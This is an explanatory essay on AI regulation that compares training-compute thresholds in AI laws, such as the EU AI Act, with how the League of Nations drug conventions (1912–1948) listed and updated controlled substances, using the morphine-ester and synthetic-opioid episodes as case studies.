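# Fixed thresholds in AI rules and the precedent of the League of Nations drug conventions

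## What a drug list and a compute threshold have in common

Four international agreements on addictive drugs, concluded in 1912, 1925, 1931 and 1948, determined which manufactured drugs came under control. The first three listed the drugs they covered, and chemists went on making drugs that were not on the lists. Some recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) use a number instead of a list. The number is usually an amount of computation, and a developer who uses more than that amount to train an AI model takes on legal duties. Engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Both kinds of rule record a fact about a technology at one date, and officials have to apply it at later dates.

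### Four agreements on drugs

International drug control began with a meeting in Shanghai in 1909. According to Bayer and Ghodse's 1999 history of the system, delegates from 13 countries had no power to sign a treaty and passed nine resolutions instead. A treaty followed at The Hague in 1912. Its text, published in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *The International Opium Convention, 1912, and Subsequent Relative Papers* (1921), commits governments to phase out opium smoking and to confine morphine and cocaine to "medical and legitimate purposes". Governments also promise to use their best endeavours to license the makers and sellers of these drugs and to have them record the quantities they handle.

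The Hague convention is older than the League of Nations, the intergovernmental body that the victors of the First World War founded in 1920. It came into force on 11 February 1915 among three states: China, the Netherlands and the United States. Honduras and Norway joined later that year. Membership became almost universal after 1919, according to UNODC's *The 1912 Hague International Opium Convention* (2009), a short history by the United Nations drugs office, because ratifying the peace treaties also meant ratifying the convention, as under Article 295 of the Treaty of Versailles. In December 1920 the League's Assembly took over the data collection and dispute handling that the convention had given to the Dutch government, and called for an advisory committee on the drug traffic.

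Governments negotiated several more drug treaties under the League, including one in 1936 on prosecuting traffickers. Two of these treaties lengthened the list of controlled drugs, and each tightened control at a different point in the supply chain. The earlier one, signed at Geneva in February 1925, dealt mainly with trade across borders. An exporter needed an authorisation from its own government, which could issue one only after seeing an import certificate from the receiving country. The convention also created a Permanent Central Board to supervise the trade. Bayer and Ghodse estimate that at least 100 tonnes of opiates and cocaine leaked from legal factories into illicit traffic between 1925 and 1929, before these controls worked.

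In 1931 governments moved from controlling the drug trade to limiting manufacture. The *International Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution* (1931), in the U.S. State Department's text, required each government to submit a yearly estimate of its medical and scientific needs for each drug. A country could then manufacture only enough to meet its estimate, its export orders and its agreed stocks. The convention entered into force on 9 July 1933, according to the United Nations' register.

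The last of the four, the Paris Protocol of 1948, came from the United Nations after the League had dissolved. It extended the 1931 controls to synthetic opioids, such as pethidine and methadone, which drug companies had begun to sell. These drugs have morphine-like effects but are made without opium.

The table below uses three chemical terms. Alkaloids, such as morphine and cocaine, are nitrogen-containing compounds of a kind that many plants make. Ecgonine is a compound that manufacturers can turn into cocaine. A morphine ester is made by joining morphine to an acid, and heroin is the best-known example. The last column gives each agreement's updating clause, a provision that lets someone change a list or number without a new treaty or statute.

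| Agreement | Signed | In force | Substances covered | Updating clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention | 23 January 1912 | 11 February 1915, among three states | Opium, morphine, cocaine, heroin | Article 14(d): each state extends its own laws to harmful new derivatives of morphine or cocaine and to other opium alkaloids |
| Geneva Convention | 19 February 1925 | 25 September 1928 | Opium, morphine, heroin, coca leaf, cocaine, ecgonine, Indian hemp (cannabis) | Article 10: the League's Health Committee recommends a drug for control, and states choose whether to accept |
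| Limitation Convention | 13 July 1931 | 9 July 1933 | Morphine and its esters, cocaine, codeine and a list of related compounds | Article 11: the Health Committee's decision binds every party, but only for new products obtained from opium or coca alkaloids |
| Paris Protocol | 19 November 1948 | 1 December 1949 | No list of its own; addictive drugs outside the 1931 convention | Article 1: the World Health Organization's decision binds every party |

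### Why lawmakers count computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A developer trains an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model fits a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP, where 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

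Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, like the distance a car has travelled, while FLOP/s measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a defence of such thresholds by two governance researchers, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a developer would need roughly a thousand of them for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and more in practice, since chips seldom run at their rated speed.

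Developers can calculate a model's total training compute in two ways, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call hardware-based and parameter-based in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. For the parameter method, a common rule of thumb with language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A developer can therefore estimate before training that a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens will use about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

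That early estimate is much of what attracts lawmakers to a compute threshold. Nobody can test what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may have been stolen or released. Developers reserve compute in advance, however, so a provider can know before training ends whether its model will cross the line, as Recital 112 of the European Union's AI Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles) points out. Heim and Koessler add that the count costs little to make, and that a company renting out the chips can check it without seeing the developer's data or design. A compute threshold also spares small firms, since on their 2024 figures, renting the chips for a final training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and a run of 10^26 about $70 million.

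A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and some state laws use compute too.

Compute is not harmful in itself, but it serves as an easily measured proxy for risk, to which it is indirectly connected. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, the size of its errors in predicting data. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous if someone misuses them or they pursue aims their makers did not intend. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and the danger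 from a given ability depends on who wants to abuse it and how well a society can cope. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and concludes that it should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it as a first filter to select models for closer testing. They were partly answering Hooker, who had warned in 2024 that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete.

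### The proxy in a drug list

A drug list also relies on a proxy. Governments in 1912 cared about addiction, which a customs laboratory cannot measure in a seized packet. A chemist can identify a molecule, so the Hague convention defined morphine, cocaine and heroin by their chemical formulas.

The drug conventions contained numerical thresholds. The Hague convention applied to medicines with more than 0.2 per cent morphine, or more than 0.1 per cent cocaine or heroin. In 1925 governments abolished the heroin figure, so that a preparation with any heroin in it came under control (*International Convention relating to Dangerous Drugs*, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1928, Article 4). They had to write a new treaty to do this, because the updating clause of 1912 allowed them to add substances but not to alter a percentage. The change took more than three years from signature to come into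 force. This is probably the closest parallel in the drug conventions to moving a compute threshold.

### How a fixed rule ages

A rule is under-inclusive if it misses things as dangerous as those it covers. Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a developer finds a training method that produces the same hacking ability with 10^24 FLOP. The new model is as dangerous as the ones the law was written for, but the law places no obligations on its developer.

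The opposite fault is over-inclusiveness, where a rule covers things that no longer warrant it. Suppose the same law is still in force ten years later. Chips have become cheap, defenders have learned to cope with anything a 10^25 model can do, and a university department that trains a chatbot for its students has to file safety reports that lawmakers designed for the world's largest companies.

A compute threshold can develop both faults at once, and fixing one makes the other worse. Heim and Koessler say it is not obvious whether the threshold should move up or down. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips and evidence that models just above the line are harmless are reasons to raise it. A regulator who cut the number every year would bring more and more small developers with little to report under the rules.

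Drug lists became outdated because new drugs appeared that they didn't cover. The existing entry for morphine stayed accurate, since morphine was as addictive in 1948 as it had been in 1912. A compute threshold can become outdated even if no one invents a new kind of AI, because the same 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model as methods improve.

The 1925 Geneva convention made some provision for over-inclusion. Under Article 8, the League's Health Committee could release a medicine from control if its other ingredients made addiction impossible. That finding applied to every party, whereas a state could decline the Committee's recommendation to add a drug.

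### Item, test and procedure

The text of such a rule can set three things, and separating them helps show where the rule goes wrong. The first is the item under control, such as heroin or 10^25 FLOP. The second is the test for adding items, which describes what belongs on the list. The third is the procedure for applying the test, including who decides, how fast, and whether the decision is binding.

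In the Hague convention, the items were the named drugs, and the test for new ones was whether they were "liable to similar abuse and productive of like ill-effects". There was hardly any procedure, because governments were to go by generally recognised scientific research but the text didn't say who would decide what was generally recognised. The Geneva convention kept almost the same test and had a committee apply it. The Paris Protocol, the United Nations' *Protocol Bringing under International Control Drugs Outside the Scope of the Convention* (1948), lists no drugs. It consists almost entirely of a test and a procedure, in which a government reports a suspect drug and the World Health Organization decides.

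The EU AI Act can be divided the same way. The item is 10^25 FLOP. The test, in *Recital 111* on the European Commission's AI Act site, is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The recital describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for those capabilities. The procedure is in Article 51, which directs the Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the number by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects. The Commission can also designate a single model regardless of its compute. Its guidance page, *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

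An outdated item does little damage if the procedure for changing it is quick. A narrow test is harder to overcome, because even a fast and binding procedure cannot add something the test excludes. Where states may ignore the result, as under the Geneva convention, even a broad test does not guarantee that a drug comes under control everywhere.

### The usual account of the drug treaties

According to a common account, the early drug treaties fixed their lists of drugs in the treaty text, so each advance in chemistry made the lists out of date, and governments had to keep amending or replacing the treaties. This account offers an appealing precedent to anyone who doubts that a numerical threshold in an AI law can last.

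The claim is partly right. The drug conventions listed the drugs they controlled in the treaty text, and new drugs fell outside those lists. Governments acknowledged this in the preamble to the Paris Protocol, where they gave "the progress of modern pharmacology and chemistry" as their reason for acting.

The drug agreements of 1912, 1925, 1931 and 1948 all had an updating clause, beginning with Article 14(d) of the 1912 Hague convention. The need for longer lists does not explain most of the treaty-making. Governments lengthened the list in 1925 and 1931, but in the 1925 preamble they complained of contraband and asked for closer supervision of trade, and in 1931 they wanted to limit manufacture. Only the 1948 Protocol had new drugs as its main purpose. The agreements also replaced only some of the earlier rules. Under its Article 31, the 1925 Geneva convention replaced three of the Hague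 convention's six chapters, including the one on morphine and cocaine, between the states that joined it. The 1931 convention then applied the Geneva trade rules to its own list, and the Protocol applied the 1931 rules to further drugs. No treaty replaced the earlier ones as a whole until the Single Convention of 1961.

The drafters expected chemists to produce new drugs and wrote updating clauses to cover them, but dangerous drugs still reached the market outside the treaties. The cases of the morphine esters and the synthetic opioids can show whether those clauses were too narrow, too slow or not binding enough. This matters for AI law because the EU's compute threshold also has an updating clause.

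## Morphine esters under the 1912 and 1925 conventions

The first well-documented evasion of a treaty's drug list took place in the second half of the 1920s, when factories in Europe turned tonnes of morphine into drugs that acted like heroin. The main product was benzoylmorphine, and another was acetylpropionylmorphine. Like heroin, both are morphine esters, and they differ from it only in the acids joined to the morphine. *Esters of Morphine* (1953), a short United Nations history of the trade, describes them as analogous to heroin in every way and without any medical advantage, and concludes that manufacturers made them simply to supply addicts.

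### The derivatives clause of 1912

Article 14(d) of the Hague convention required governments to apply their laws on morphine and cocaine to "all new derivatives" of those drugs, and to every other opium alkaloid, if "scientific research, generally recognized" showed that the substance was open to similar abuse and had similar ill effects. A derivative is a compound made from another, so every ester of morphine is a derivative of it. The clause's wording therefore covered the ester benzoylmorphine, provided that such research showed it was open to similar abuse and had similar ill effects.

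The convention did not assign that job to anyone. No international body could study a suspect drug or announce a result, so a government that preferred to wait could always say that recognition was not yet general. A state with good laboratories might find that a new drug was addictive and so have to control it, while a neighbour without laboratories had no such duty. Even a willing government only had to extend its existing morphine laws to the new drug, and those laws might be weak.

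The League faced this problem as early as 1921, when its Assembly, at the request of the French representative, asked the Advisory Committee on Traffic in Opium and Other Dangerous Drugs to consider harmful drugs that the 1912 convention did not mention. The committee, made up of government representatives and a few expert assessors, sent a list to national health departments. A joint sub-committee with the League's Health Committee then recommended controls on four derivatives of ecgonine, the cocaine precursor. The Advisory Committee noted the report but took no further action. Article 14(d) probably did not cover these four derivatives, because chemists had discovered them before 1912 and they were therefore not "new".

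The Hague Convention's promise to confine morphine and cocaine to "medical and legitimate purposes" was a weak fallback, because a government could call the manufacture of a drug legitimate if its own laws allowed it, wherever the drug ended up.

### What the 1925 text left out

Article 4 of the Geneva convention covered morphine, heroin and their salts, but did not mention morphine's derivatives as a class. A salt such as morphine hydrochloride still contains morphine itself, whereas in an ester the acid has become part of the molecule. Benzoylmorphine, an ester, is therefore a different substance from the morphine defined by the treaty's formula.

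On this point the 1925 convention was narrower than the Hague chapter it replaced between its members. Governments that joined it accepted stricter trade controls, but in their dealings with one another, Article 10 replaced the derivatives clause.

The Advisory Committee discussed the result in April 1928, and *Esters of Morphine* quotes the minutes at length. The chairman said it was well known that whenever a narcotic came under the conventions, manufacturers rushed to make another that might escape them, at least for a time. (Chip makers later did something similar when they designed products to fall below US export limits.) In this case manufacturers had "adroitly taken advantage" of the words "morphine and its salts" in Article 4. The chairman said the question would not arise if the article covered morphine and its derivatives, and that governments should consider this when they revised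 the convention.

L. A. Lyall, the committee's assessor for Far Eastern conditions, then said that all derivatives of morphine came within the Hague convention, and asked whether he was wrong to think that this convention was in force. The French member, Bourgois, replied that the Hague obligations would continue for states that had not adopted the Geneva convention, and between those states and the ones that had.

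Lyall had the stronger argument. The Geneva convention did not come into force until 25 September 1928, five months later, so in April only the Hague convention was binding. A gap in Article 4 could not yet have released a manufacturer from any treaty obligation. The gap that mattered was in national law, although some governments may have drafted their laws with the 1925 list in mind. In its resolution, printed in the League of Nations' *Resolutions of the Assembly, the Council and the Advisory Committee* (1929), the committee described benzoylmorphine and the other esters as falling "outside the provisions of most national laws". It urged governments to place benzoylmorphine under the same controls as morphine immediately, without waiting for the Article 10 procedure to finish. Article 14(d) already obliged them to do roughly this.

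### Article 10, step by step

Article 10 grew out of a British proposal at the Geneva conference of 1924–25. Britain wanted an international authority, instead of each state, to decide whether a drug resembled those already under control. The procedure that the delegates settled on had five steps:

1. The League's Health Committee, a panel of senior medical officials and professors, referred a suspect drug to the Permanent Committee of the Office international d'hygiène publique, an intergovernmental health office in Paris, for advice and a report.
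2. With that advice in hand, the Health Committee decided whether the drug was "liable to similar abuse and productive of similar ill-effects" as the drugs under control.
3. If it was, the Health Committee informed the Council, the League's executive body, and recommended that the convention apply to the drug.
4. The Council passed the recommendation to every party to the convention.
5. Any party that accepted it notified the Secretary-General, who told the others. The convention then applied to the drug, but only between the parties that had accepted.

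Egypt, where many of the drugs from European factories ended up, had asked the conference to make the Health Committee's decisions binding on all parties. Other delegates objected strongly. One called the idea "an unreserved surrender of sovereign authority", and the conference rejected it by 17 votes to 2. A party that disliked a recommendation could leave it unanswered, without refusing it or giving reasons. Officials who issued export permits would have to keep track of which countries had accepted the recommendation for each drug. Article 10 also did not provide for temporary control, so a factory could lawfully keep making a drug while the experts considered it.

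The Office's Permanent Committee reported on benzoylmorphine on 15 May 1928. In October, a few weeks after the convention came into force, the Health Committee found that benzoylmorphine and "the morphine esters generally" could produce addiction and recommended that governments bring them under the convention. It made the same recommendation for dilaudide, a painkiller now better known as hydromorphone.

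"Generally" was too imprecise for a legal text. At its next session, in 1929, the Health Committee declared that it had meant "all morphine esters without exception", though it left open the possibility of releasing any ester that later proved harmless. The committee no longer needed evidence about each compound, which was a considerable change in approach. If a manufacturer switched to a new morphine ester, that ester would already be on the list, at least in countries that had accepted the recommendation.

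The convention exempted medicines containing no more than 0.2 per cent morphine, but the Health Committee had still not decided whether a similar exemption applied to medicines containing a little benzoylmorphine. It had also not dealt with the salts of the esters. On 7 May 1929 the Paris Office gave its opinion that medicines containing any amount of a morphine ester should be controlled, as with heroin. The Health Committee adopted that opinion ten months later, on 8 March 1930, according to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Fifteenth Session* (1930).

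In its opinion, the Office also attacked numerical limits in general. It called the percentages in Article 4 "wholly arbitrary", because what mattered was the total quantity of narcotic in a medicine and what the maker had combined it with. Its example was chlorodyne, a British remedy containing chloroform and morphine. The 1885 formula contained 0.17 per cent morphine, just inside the limit, yet people in some countries consumed chlorodyne on a large scale and could become addicted. The experts wanted no percentage limit for any drug newly brought under the convention. They could not change the limit for morphine itself until governments revised the treaty, because Article 10 allowed the League to propose new drugs but not new limits.

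The decision on the salts was much faster. The League and the Office had agreed to let a small commission of the Office decide in place of its Permanent Committee. The Office's experts recommended control of the salts at a meeting in Berne on 3 January 1930, the commission approved this on 7 March, and the Health Committee adopted it the next day. The League's minutes list five men at the commission's meeting, all of them also members of the Health Committee. By then, the required consultation with a second body took extra time but brought in few new opinions. The League sent the decision to governments in a notice dated 24 March, *Application of Articles 8 and 10 of the International Opium Convention* (1930).

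*Esters of Morphine* puts the time needed to reach a decision under Article 10 at a year and a half or more. The length depends on which events are taken as the start and end. The procedure was already under way in April 1928, when the Advisory Committee called for emergency action. The recommendation on benzoylmorphine came six months later, in October 1928, and the decision on medicines and salts took another 17 months, until March 1930. Acceptance by governments then took more time. An archive inventory, *Opium*, lists a file of the League's correspondence with France about the esters and dilaudide, dated January 1929 to March 1931.

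### How much morphine went into esters

All estimates of ester output are inferred, because nobody counted the esters as they left the factories. Published figures for Germany and Switzerland grouped them with codeine and ethylmorphine, which doctors prescribed in large amounts, as "drugs not covered by the Convention". Switzerland first reported benzoylmorphine separately in 1930, the year it brought the drug under control.

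The Permanent Central Board estimated that about 12 tonnes of morphine reached the illicit traffic as esters in 1929. It reasoned that traffickers must be the customers, because factories were making large quantities of the esters and these had no known medical or scientific use. The Board warned that it could not say its calculations had "any claim to accuracy" and that the figure was only its judgment from the information it had.

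A second estimate, for 1925 to 1929, is about 36 tonnes of morphine. The League's secretariat reached it by comparing trade statistics in the *Analysis of the international trade in morphine, diacetylmorphine and cocaine* (1931). That total may include some other drugs outside the convention. If both figures are roughly right, a third of the five-year total was from 1929, the year after the Health Committee's first recommendation.

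The best check on these numbers is what happened when the two governments imposed controls. The table shows how much morphine German and Swiss manufacturers converted into drugs outside the convention, based on figures in *Esters of Morphine*.

| Year | Germany (kg) | Switzerland (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 18,620 | 5,475 |
| 1930 | 9,060 | 1,875 |
| 1931 | 4,060 | – |
| 1932 | 5,195 | – |
| 1933 | 4,861 | – |

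Switzerland imposed full control on 1 February 1930, and its figure fell by about two thirds within the year. It separately reported another 123 kg of benzoylmorphine. The German figure fell by 78 per cent in two years, then stayed near the level of ordinary medical demand for codeine and ethylmorphine, which had taken 3,890 kg in 1921. Even if 6 tonnes, a generous allowance, went to German medical production in 1929, more than 12 tonnes remain unexplained.

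Germany's surplus alone therefore matches the Board's estimate for the whole world. Adding the fall in Switzerland brings the total to about 16 tonnes. This calculation is no more exact than the Board's, because it assumes that medical demand in 1929 was similar to that in the following years and counts the entire Swiss fall as esters. But it does suggest that the Board was not exaggerating.

In one shipment in 1928, traffickers sent six tonnes of benzoylmorphine to Dairen, a port in north-east China then under Japanese control, for sale in China. Officials seized 1,350 kg, and more than 4.5 tonnes got through. Lyall later told the Advisory Committee that the seized part was equivalent to 270 million maximum medical doses of heroin, of 5 milligrams each. He believed that 2,700 doses were enough to ruin one person, so by his reckoning the seized drugs alone were enough to ruin 100,000 people.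 On the same assumptions, the part that got through was enough to ruin more than 300,000. The figure of 2,700 doses is a guess, and both estimates assume that benzoylmorphine is as strong as heroin.

### Why control came so late

The chairman's missing word, "derivatives", would have closed the gap in the 1925 convention, but it would not have stopped the trade by itself. Heroin had been on the list since 1912, and it too was diverted from licensed factories. The New Zealand Herald (1930) reported a statement to the League by Russell Pasha, the head of the Cairo Narcotics Bureau, that a single firm in Mulhouse, in eastern France, had made and exported more than six tonnes of heroin between 1926 and 1929. That was several times the world's annual medical need. Bayer and Ghodse estimate that a total of at least 100 tonnes of opiates and cocaine was diverted from legal factories in those years,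 which is far more than the estimates for esters. The two figures measure different things, but most of the diverted drugs were probably ones that the treaties already named.

The slow ratification of the Geneva convention did harm indirectly. The convention could not take effect until seven members of the League's Council had ratified it, including two with permanent seats, and nearly two years after the conference only two had done so. In early 1929, with the convention in force, more than half the League's members were still outside it, according to the League of Nations resolutions. The delay did not hold up the experts' work on benzoylmorphine much, because the Paris Office reported on the drug four months before the convention came into force. But until the convention was in force, there was no Central Board to collect and compare trade figures. In early 1927 the Advisory Committee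 complained that it knew almost nothing about where traffickers got their supplies, and it learned of the large-scale manufacture of benzoylmorphine only in 1928, when the trade was probably two or three years old. Much of the delay in controlling benzoylmorphine therefore came before anyone had identified a drug to submit under Article 10.

*Esters of Morphine* gives considerable weight to governments' slowness to act when the people taking the drugs lived elsewhere. The esters were made in Europe, and many of the addicts were in China. The German and Swiss figures support this point about governments. Both countries cut the trade sharply with ordinary national controls, which no treaty had prevented them from using in 1926. The resolution of April 1928 had asked for such controls, and the two largest falls came about two years later.

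The same dates also allow a more favourable view of the League. Germany and Switzerland tightened their controls after the Health Committee had made its recommendations, and by March 1930 Britain had placed the esters' salts under strict control as well. An agreed finding from an international committee may have given health ministries an argument against their own exporters. It may also have reassured each government that its neighbours would act, since a country that closed its factories alone could expect to lose some of the business to them. On this reading, Article 10 worked as a form of pressure, after a long delay. The production figures do not show how much of the fall was due to the recommendation and how much to embarrassment over seizures such as the one at Dairen.

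Manufacturers picked benzoylmorphine because of its legal status and abandoned it when that status changed. Very little of the episode was technological lag, in the sense of chemists inventing something the drafters could not have foreseen. Heroin is also a morphine ester, and the drafters of the 1912 convention had named it and provided for further derivatives.

The 1925 drafters dealt better with synthetic morphine, a more distant possibility. In December 1929, when nobody had yet put it on the market, the Polish delegation argued that the convention did not apply to it because the text defined morphine as an alkaloid of opium. The Paris Office's experts disagreed. The definition included a chemical formula, so they considered anything with that formula to be morphine, whatever it was made from. Two people at the experts' meeting had attended the Geneva conference, and they recalled that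 delegates had included the formula partly to cover synthetic morphine. The formula also excluded benzoylmorphine, since an ester of morphine has a different one.

Dilaudide is a better example of chemists outpacing the list, because it was a useful medicine that the 1925 convention did not name. German manufacturers converted an average of only 50 kg of morphine a year into it between 1930 and 1933, after they were required to report it separately.

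In 1930 Herbert May, a member of the Central Board, proposed preventing evasion by extending the convention to every alkaloid of opium and coca and every derivative of the listed drugs, except those that the Health Committee found not to be addictive. Manufacturers could then no longer have sold a new product freely while the experts deliberated. The Advisory Committee agreed that Article 10 was too slow, but it would not recommend changing the procedure. It asked the Health Committee to finish its work on each drug within six months if possible. At the rate the Central Board estimated for 1929, factories could have turned another six tonnes of morphine into esters in six months.

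## Synthetic opioids, the 1931 convention and the 1948 Protocol

In 1931 governments adopted much of what Herbert May had proposed. The conference that met in Geneva from 27 May to 13 July put every morphine ester on the treaty list, along with dilaudide and other drugs the Health Committee had recommended under Article 10, so parties could no longer decline to control them. Article 11 of the new convention banned the sale of any product not previously sold until the producing country's government was satisfied that it had medical or scientific value.

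The delegates also made the experts' decisions binding, which the conference of 1924–25 had refused to do. This time nobody repeated the old objections about sovereignty, probably because of the new limits on manufacture. Those limits were based on national estimates, which would have been of little use if neighbouring countries counted different drugs.

### How Article 11 worked

Suppose a Swiss firm made a new painkiller from morphine in 1934. The firm could not sell it until the Swiss government was satisfied that it had some medical or scientific value. This test should have stopped benzoylmorphine, which had no known medical use. If the government approved the painkiller, it had to immediately notify the League's Secretary-General, who then told the other parties and the Health Committee. While the experts studied the drug, the firm could make only enough for Switzerland's medical and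 scientific needs and for export orders that complied with the convention.

The Health Committee consulted the Paris Office and decided whether the painkiller was addictive. If it was, it joined morphine in Group I, the stricter of the convention's two sets of controls. If it was not addictive but could be converted into a drug that was, a panel of three experts chose between Group I and the milder Group II, which covered widely used medicines such as codeine. The government concerned picked one expert, the League's Advisory Committee picked another, and those two picked the third. Every party had to apply the decision as soon as the Secretary-General's notice arrived, and any party could later ask for a review.

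The conference added the interim limit on manufacture very late. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution* (1931), dated 7 July, contains the ban and the binding decision but no control in between, and governments signed the final text six days later. The United States had wanted import certificates and export permits to apply during the waiting period. Opponents replied that this would set up worldwide controls that governments might have to abandon within two or three months. The Americans then proposed the limit on manufacture, which brought in the export permits indirectly, and the conference adopted it.

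A government could exempt a new product from the interim limit by deciding for itself that the product was neither addictive nor convertible into something addictive. The Health Committee could overrule that decision later, but until then the firm could make as much as it liked. This was a weakness because doctors usually learn that a drug relieves pain well before they learn that it is addictive.

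By the start of 1952, Article 11 had brought only two drugs under control, desomorphine and metopon, both made from opium alkaloids. The article's ban may have discouraged manufacturers from trying new derivatives. Chemists were also finding painkillers that it did not cover.

### A class defined by chemistry

Article 11 applied only to products "obtained from" the phenanthrene alkaloids of opium or the ecgonine alkaloids of the coca leaf. Phenanthrene is an arrangement of three joined rings of carbon atoms. Morphine, codeine and thebaine contain it, but some other substances in opium, such as papaverine, do not. Ecgonine forms the core of the cocaine molecule, and the ecgonine alkaloids are cocaine and its close relatives in the leaf. Every drug listed in the 1931 convention belonged to one of these two families.

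The delegates were still narrowing the class in the last week of the conference. The draft of 7 July covered products of all the coca alkaloids, but the final text covered only products of the ecgonine alkaloids. They may have wanted a tight definition because Article 11 banned everything inside it by default. A ban on every new medicine that might prove addictive would have been much harder to accept, and in 1931 nobody could have said which medicines it covered.

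In the United Nations edition of the 1931 convention, Article 1 says that the listed substances count as drugs even if a manufacturer makes them synthetically. In 1933 the Advisory Committee took the same view of new derivatives under Article 11, although a synthetic product is not strictly "obtained from" opium. A factory therefore had to obey the convention if it made a derivative of morphine from industrial chemicals, but not if it made a different molecule with the effects of morphine.

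### Pethidine and methadone

In the late 1930s the German chemist Otto Eisleb and the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann were looking for a substitute for atropine, a drug that relaxes muscle spasms. Some of the compounds they tested also relieved pain. They published their results on 16 June 1939, and the best of the compounds, now better known as pethidine, went on sale in Germany as Dolantin. *Development of Synthetic Narcotic Drugs* (1956), a United Nations survey, records that the first advertisements wrongly called it non-addictive. Doctors were using it widely by the early 1940s.

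Methadone also came from Germany, where scientists had discarded it as too toxic. American researchers tested it after the war and found that it relieved pain as well as morphine at the same dose. On 24 July 1947 two experts from the US Public Health Service told the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the successor to the League's Advisory Committee, that methadone was as addictive as the most dangerous opiates. The American delegate added that his government would license it within two months and control it as a dangerous drug.

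Neither pethidine nor methadone contains the phenanthrene or ecgonine structure. Pethidine is built around a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom, and methadone around a chain of carbon atoms with two benzene rings attached. Chemists could make both without opium or coca, so Article 11 did not apply to either.

The table measures the delay up to 5 March 1951, when the Secretary-General of the United Nations sent governments a binding decision on both drugs.

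| | Pethidine | Methadone |
|---|---|---|
| First published evidence of pain relief | June 1939 | 1946, from American tests |
| Medical use | Widespread by the early 1940s | US licence expected by September 1947 |
| Binding international control | 5 March 1951 | 5 March 1951 |
| Delay from first evidence | 11 years 8 months | 4 to 5 years |
| Delay from medical use | About 10 years | About 3½ years |

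During these delays, some countries controlled the drugs under national law. The United States planned to restrict methadone from the day it licensed it, and other countries put one or both drugs under their own narcotics laws. The treaty gap mattered most where national law had the same gap. The *Progress Report on the Work of the Division of Narcotic Drugs* (1950) records that Switzerland told the United Nations in September 1950 that its federal law did not yet cover synthetic drugs. The cantons controlled them, and the federal authorities were prepared to issue export permits if an importing country asked for them.

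Production was large by then. According to *Development of Synthetic Narcotic Drugs*, the world made 7,423 kg of pethidine in 1950, the last full year before binding control, and 12,154 kg in 1951. Methadone production was much smaller, at 521 kg in 1951. Most of both drugs presumably went to patients, and there is no estimate of diversion comparable to the one for the morphine esters. There is less evidence of harm. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Hundred and Second Meeting* (1950), the French delegate, Vaille, told the Commission in December 1950 that growing use of synthetic drugs had cancelled out France's gains against natural ones. Yet he also said that France had listed 586 cases of addiction in 1949, down from 773 a year earlier.

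### What the 1925 convention could still do

Article 10 of the 1925 convention covered pethidine because it applied to any narcotic drug with effects like those of the listed ones, whatever its chemistry. The World Health Organization (WHO), which had inherited the Health Committee's role, recommended that governments control pethidine, and the United Nations had issued a circular on the subject by March 1949. The Article 10 procedure was voluntary, which had looked like its main defect in 1928, and it had been slow with benzoylmorphine. But every party to the convention accepted the recommendation on pethidine, as did several states outside it.

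Acceptance brought pethidine under the 1925 trade rules but not the 1931 ones, so no binding estimate limited how much a country could make. In 1950 the Permanent Central Board still wrote, in *Present state of control*, that synthetic narcotic drugs were "not yet subject to international control", presumably meaning the 1931 system. It added that some governments had been sending it figures on these drugs for three or four years.

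Article 11 provided for a presumption against new products, interim limits and a binding decision, but none of these applied to synthetic opioids because the delegates had defined the drugs to be controlled by the chemistry they knew. The older and weaker Article 10 could cover pethidine because its test depended on a drug's effects on people. An AI law would have a similar fault if officials could quickly change its FLOP threshold but could not regulate a dangerous model whose abilities came from something other than training compute.

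### The Protocol of 1948

At the Commission's first session, in November and December 1946, the United Nations secretariat proposed a remedy that combined the wide scope of Article 10 with the binding decisions of Article 11. Amending the old treaties would have been awkward because the 1925 convention had no amendment clause, so a change would probably have needed every party's consent, and the 1931 convention used its definition of "drugs" in many articles. A separate agreement could take effect among whichever states joined it.

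The American warning about methadone in July 1947 made the matter urgent. The two experts told the Commission that a capable chemist could secretly make large amounts of the drug with equipment and materials that were openly sold, and that a single factory could flood the world with it. The Commission called for immediate action on a motion from China. Governments signed the Paris Protocol on 19 November 1948, less than sixteen months later.

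Article 1 allowed any party to notify the Secretary-General of a medical or scientific drug that the 1931 convention did not cover, if the party thought the drug liable to "the same kind of abuse" and harm as those it did cover. The Commission had changed "narcotic drugs" to "drugs" in the draft so that no addictive substance could escape control because of the wording. The WHO then decided whether the drug was addictive, or convertible into an addictive one, and whether it belonged in Group I or Group II. The decision became binding on each party when that party received it.

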